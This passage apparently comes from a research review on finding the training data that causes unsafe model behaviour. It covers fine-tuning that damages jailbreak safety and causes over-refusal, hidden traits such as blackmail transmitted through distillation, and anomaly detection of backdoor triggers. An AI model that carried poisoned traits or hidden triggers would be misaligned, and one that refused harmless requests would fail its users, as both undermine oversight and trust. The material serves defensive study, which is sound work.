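| Rewrite random examples as refusals | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
| Rewrite those predicted to help as compliance | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| Rewrite random examples as compliance | 0.346 | 0.631 | 0.444 |

Damaging the model's safety was much easier than improving it. Rewriting examples as refusals helped moderately on WildJailbreak and slightly on HarmBench, but halved the XSTest score. Luo and colleagues attribute that fall to the model refusing harmless requests, but the score fell just as far when responses were rewritten to comply, which excessive refusal can't explain. On WildJailbreak, rewriting random examples as compliance did nearly as much damage as rewriting the selected ones, so careful selection isn't always necessary to cause damage.

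Differences between the datasets may explain why deletion had a weaker effect for Luo and colleagues than for Kowal and colleagues and Goodfire. Half of each emergent-misalignment dataset was bad, and Goodfire removed 8% of the preference data, which included many pairs that directly rewarded compliance. Luo and colleagues removed 2.5% of a general dataset, in which many other examples could affect how readily a model abstains.

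They also compared influence functions with a selection method that needs less computation and uses a direction for unanswerable questions. The two methods were about equally good at choosing examples to rewrite as answers, but influence functions were much better at choosing examples to rewrite as abstentions. This is probably because many of the examples with the highest activation were already abstentions, so rewriting them changed little.

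A probe or vector filter therefore seems a reasonable first choice when the responsible examples show the behaviour, as in the medical advice and the preference data. Gradients are more useful when examples cause a behaviour without showing it, as with the maths mistakes, or when an example's relevance matters more than what its response currently shows.

### Traits that readers can't see in the data

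Sometimes the training examples that cause a behaviour don't display it. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes experiments in which a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, generated only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers acquired the trait, even though reading them would not have revealed the cause. This effect is known as subliminal learning.

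Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *GhostBusters* (November 2026), study a related problem in distillation, where one model is trained on another's responses. They cite work by Conmy in which negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship passed from the teacher model to the student, even after filtering removed the documents that obviously displayed the trait. They write that asking a language model to judge each document can work well when the documents plainly show the behaviour, but that the cause is much harder to find when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset.

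GradDiff, an unsupervised method, can reportedly identify the poisoned trait in Phantom Transfer, a collection of poisoned datasets from teachers with a hidden trait and clean datasets from teachers without it. Researchers can check the answer because they know which trait the teacher had. A developer with an ordinary dataset lacks that knowledge and usually has no clean version for comparison.

Filtering may be ineffective even with perfect scores if many examples each contribute a little to a trait. If 10,000 examples contribute equally and their effects add up, deleting any 1,000 of them removes only a tenth of the effect. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* proposes another explanation, that a model has already learned about a particular assistant's character during pretraining. Fine-tuning data that identify the model as that assistant could then bring out the whole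 character, including traits absent from the fine-tuning data.

Queries based on directions could help. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that a single vector added to the activations mediates subliminal learning in two open models. If a trait corresponds to one direction, a researcher could use that direction as the query for Concept Influence, even if no training text mentions the trait. The vector filter would be less suitable, since the evidence in each example may be too faint to stand out from its ordinary content.

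### Flagging inputs that use an unusual mechanism

Influence can also compare two inputs when neither is in the training data. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses the Bayesian influence function to detect when a network reaches its output in an unusual way, for example because an attacker has trained it to respond to a hidden trigger. The method uses SGLD to sample weight settings near the trained ones and records how the loss on each of a small set of trusted inputs varies across them. It does the same for a new input, measuring the loss against the network's own prediction so that it needs no correct label, and flags the input if this loss has a low correlation with the trusted losses. A hidden mechanism must leave normal behaviour intact, so it should depend mainly on weight directions in which the trusted loss is flat. Moving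 the weights in those directions changes the loss on a triggered input but not on the trusted ones. On image models with seven kinds of attack, the method had an average defence effectiveness rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, it ranked a triggered input as more suspicious than a normal one at least 98% of the time, even when attackers had disguised the activations to defeat other detectors. The method needs only a difference in correlation, so it may tolerate sampling errors that would make influence scores inaccurate. But nearly all the evidence comes from deliberately planted triggers, and a naturally learned mechanism that shares more weights with normal behaviour could be harder to detect.
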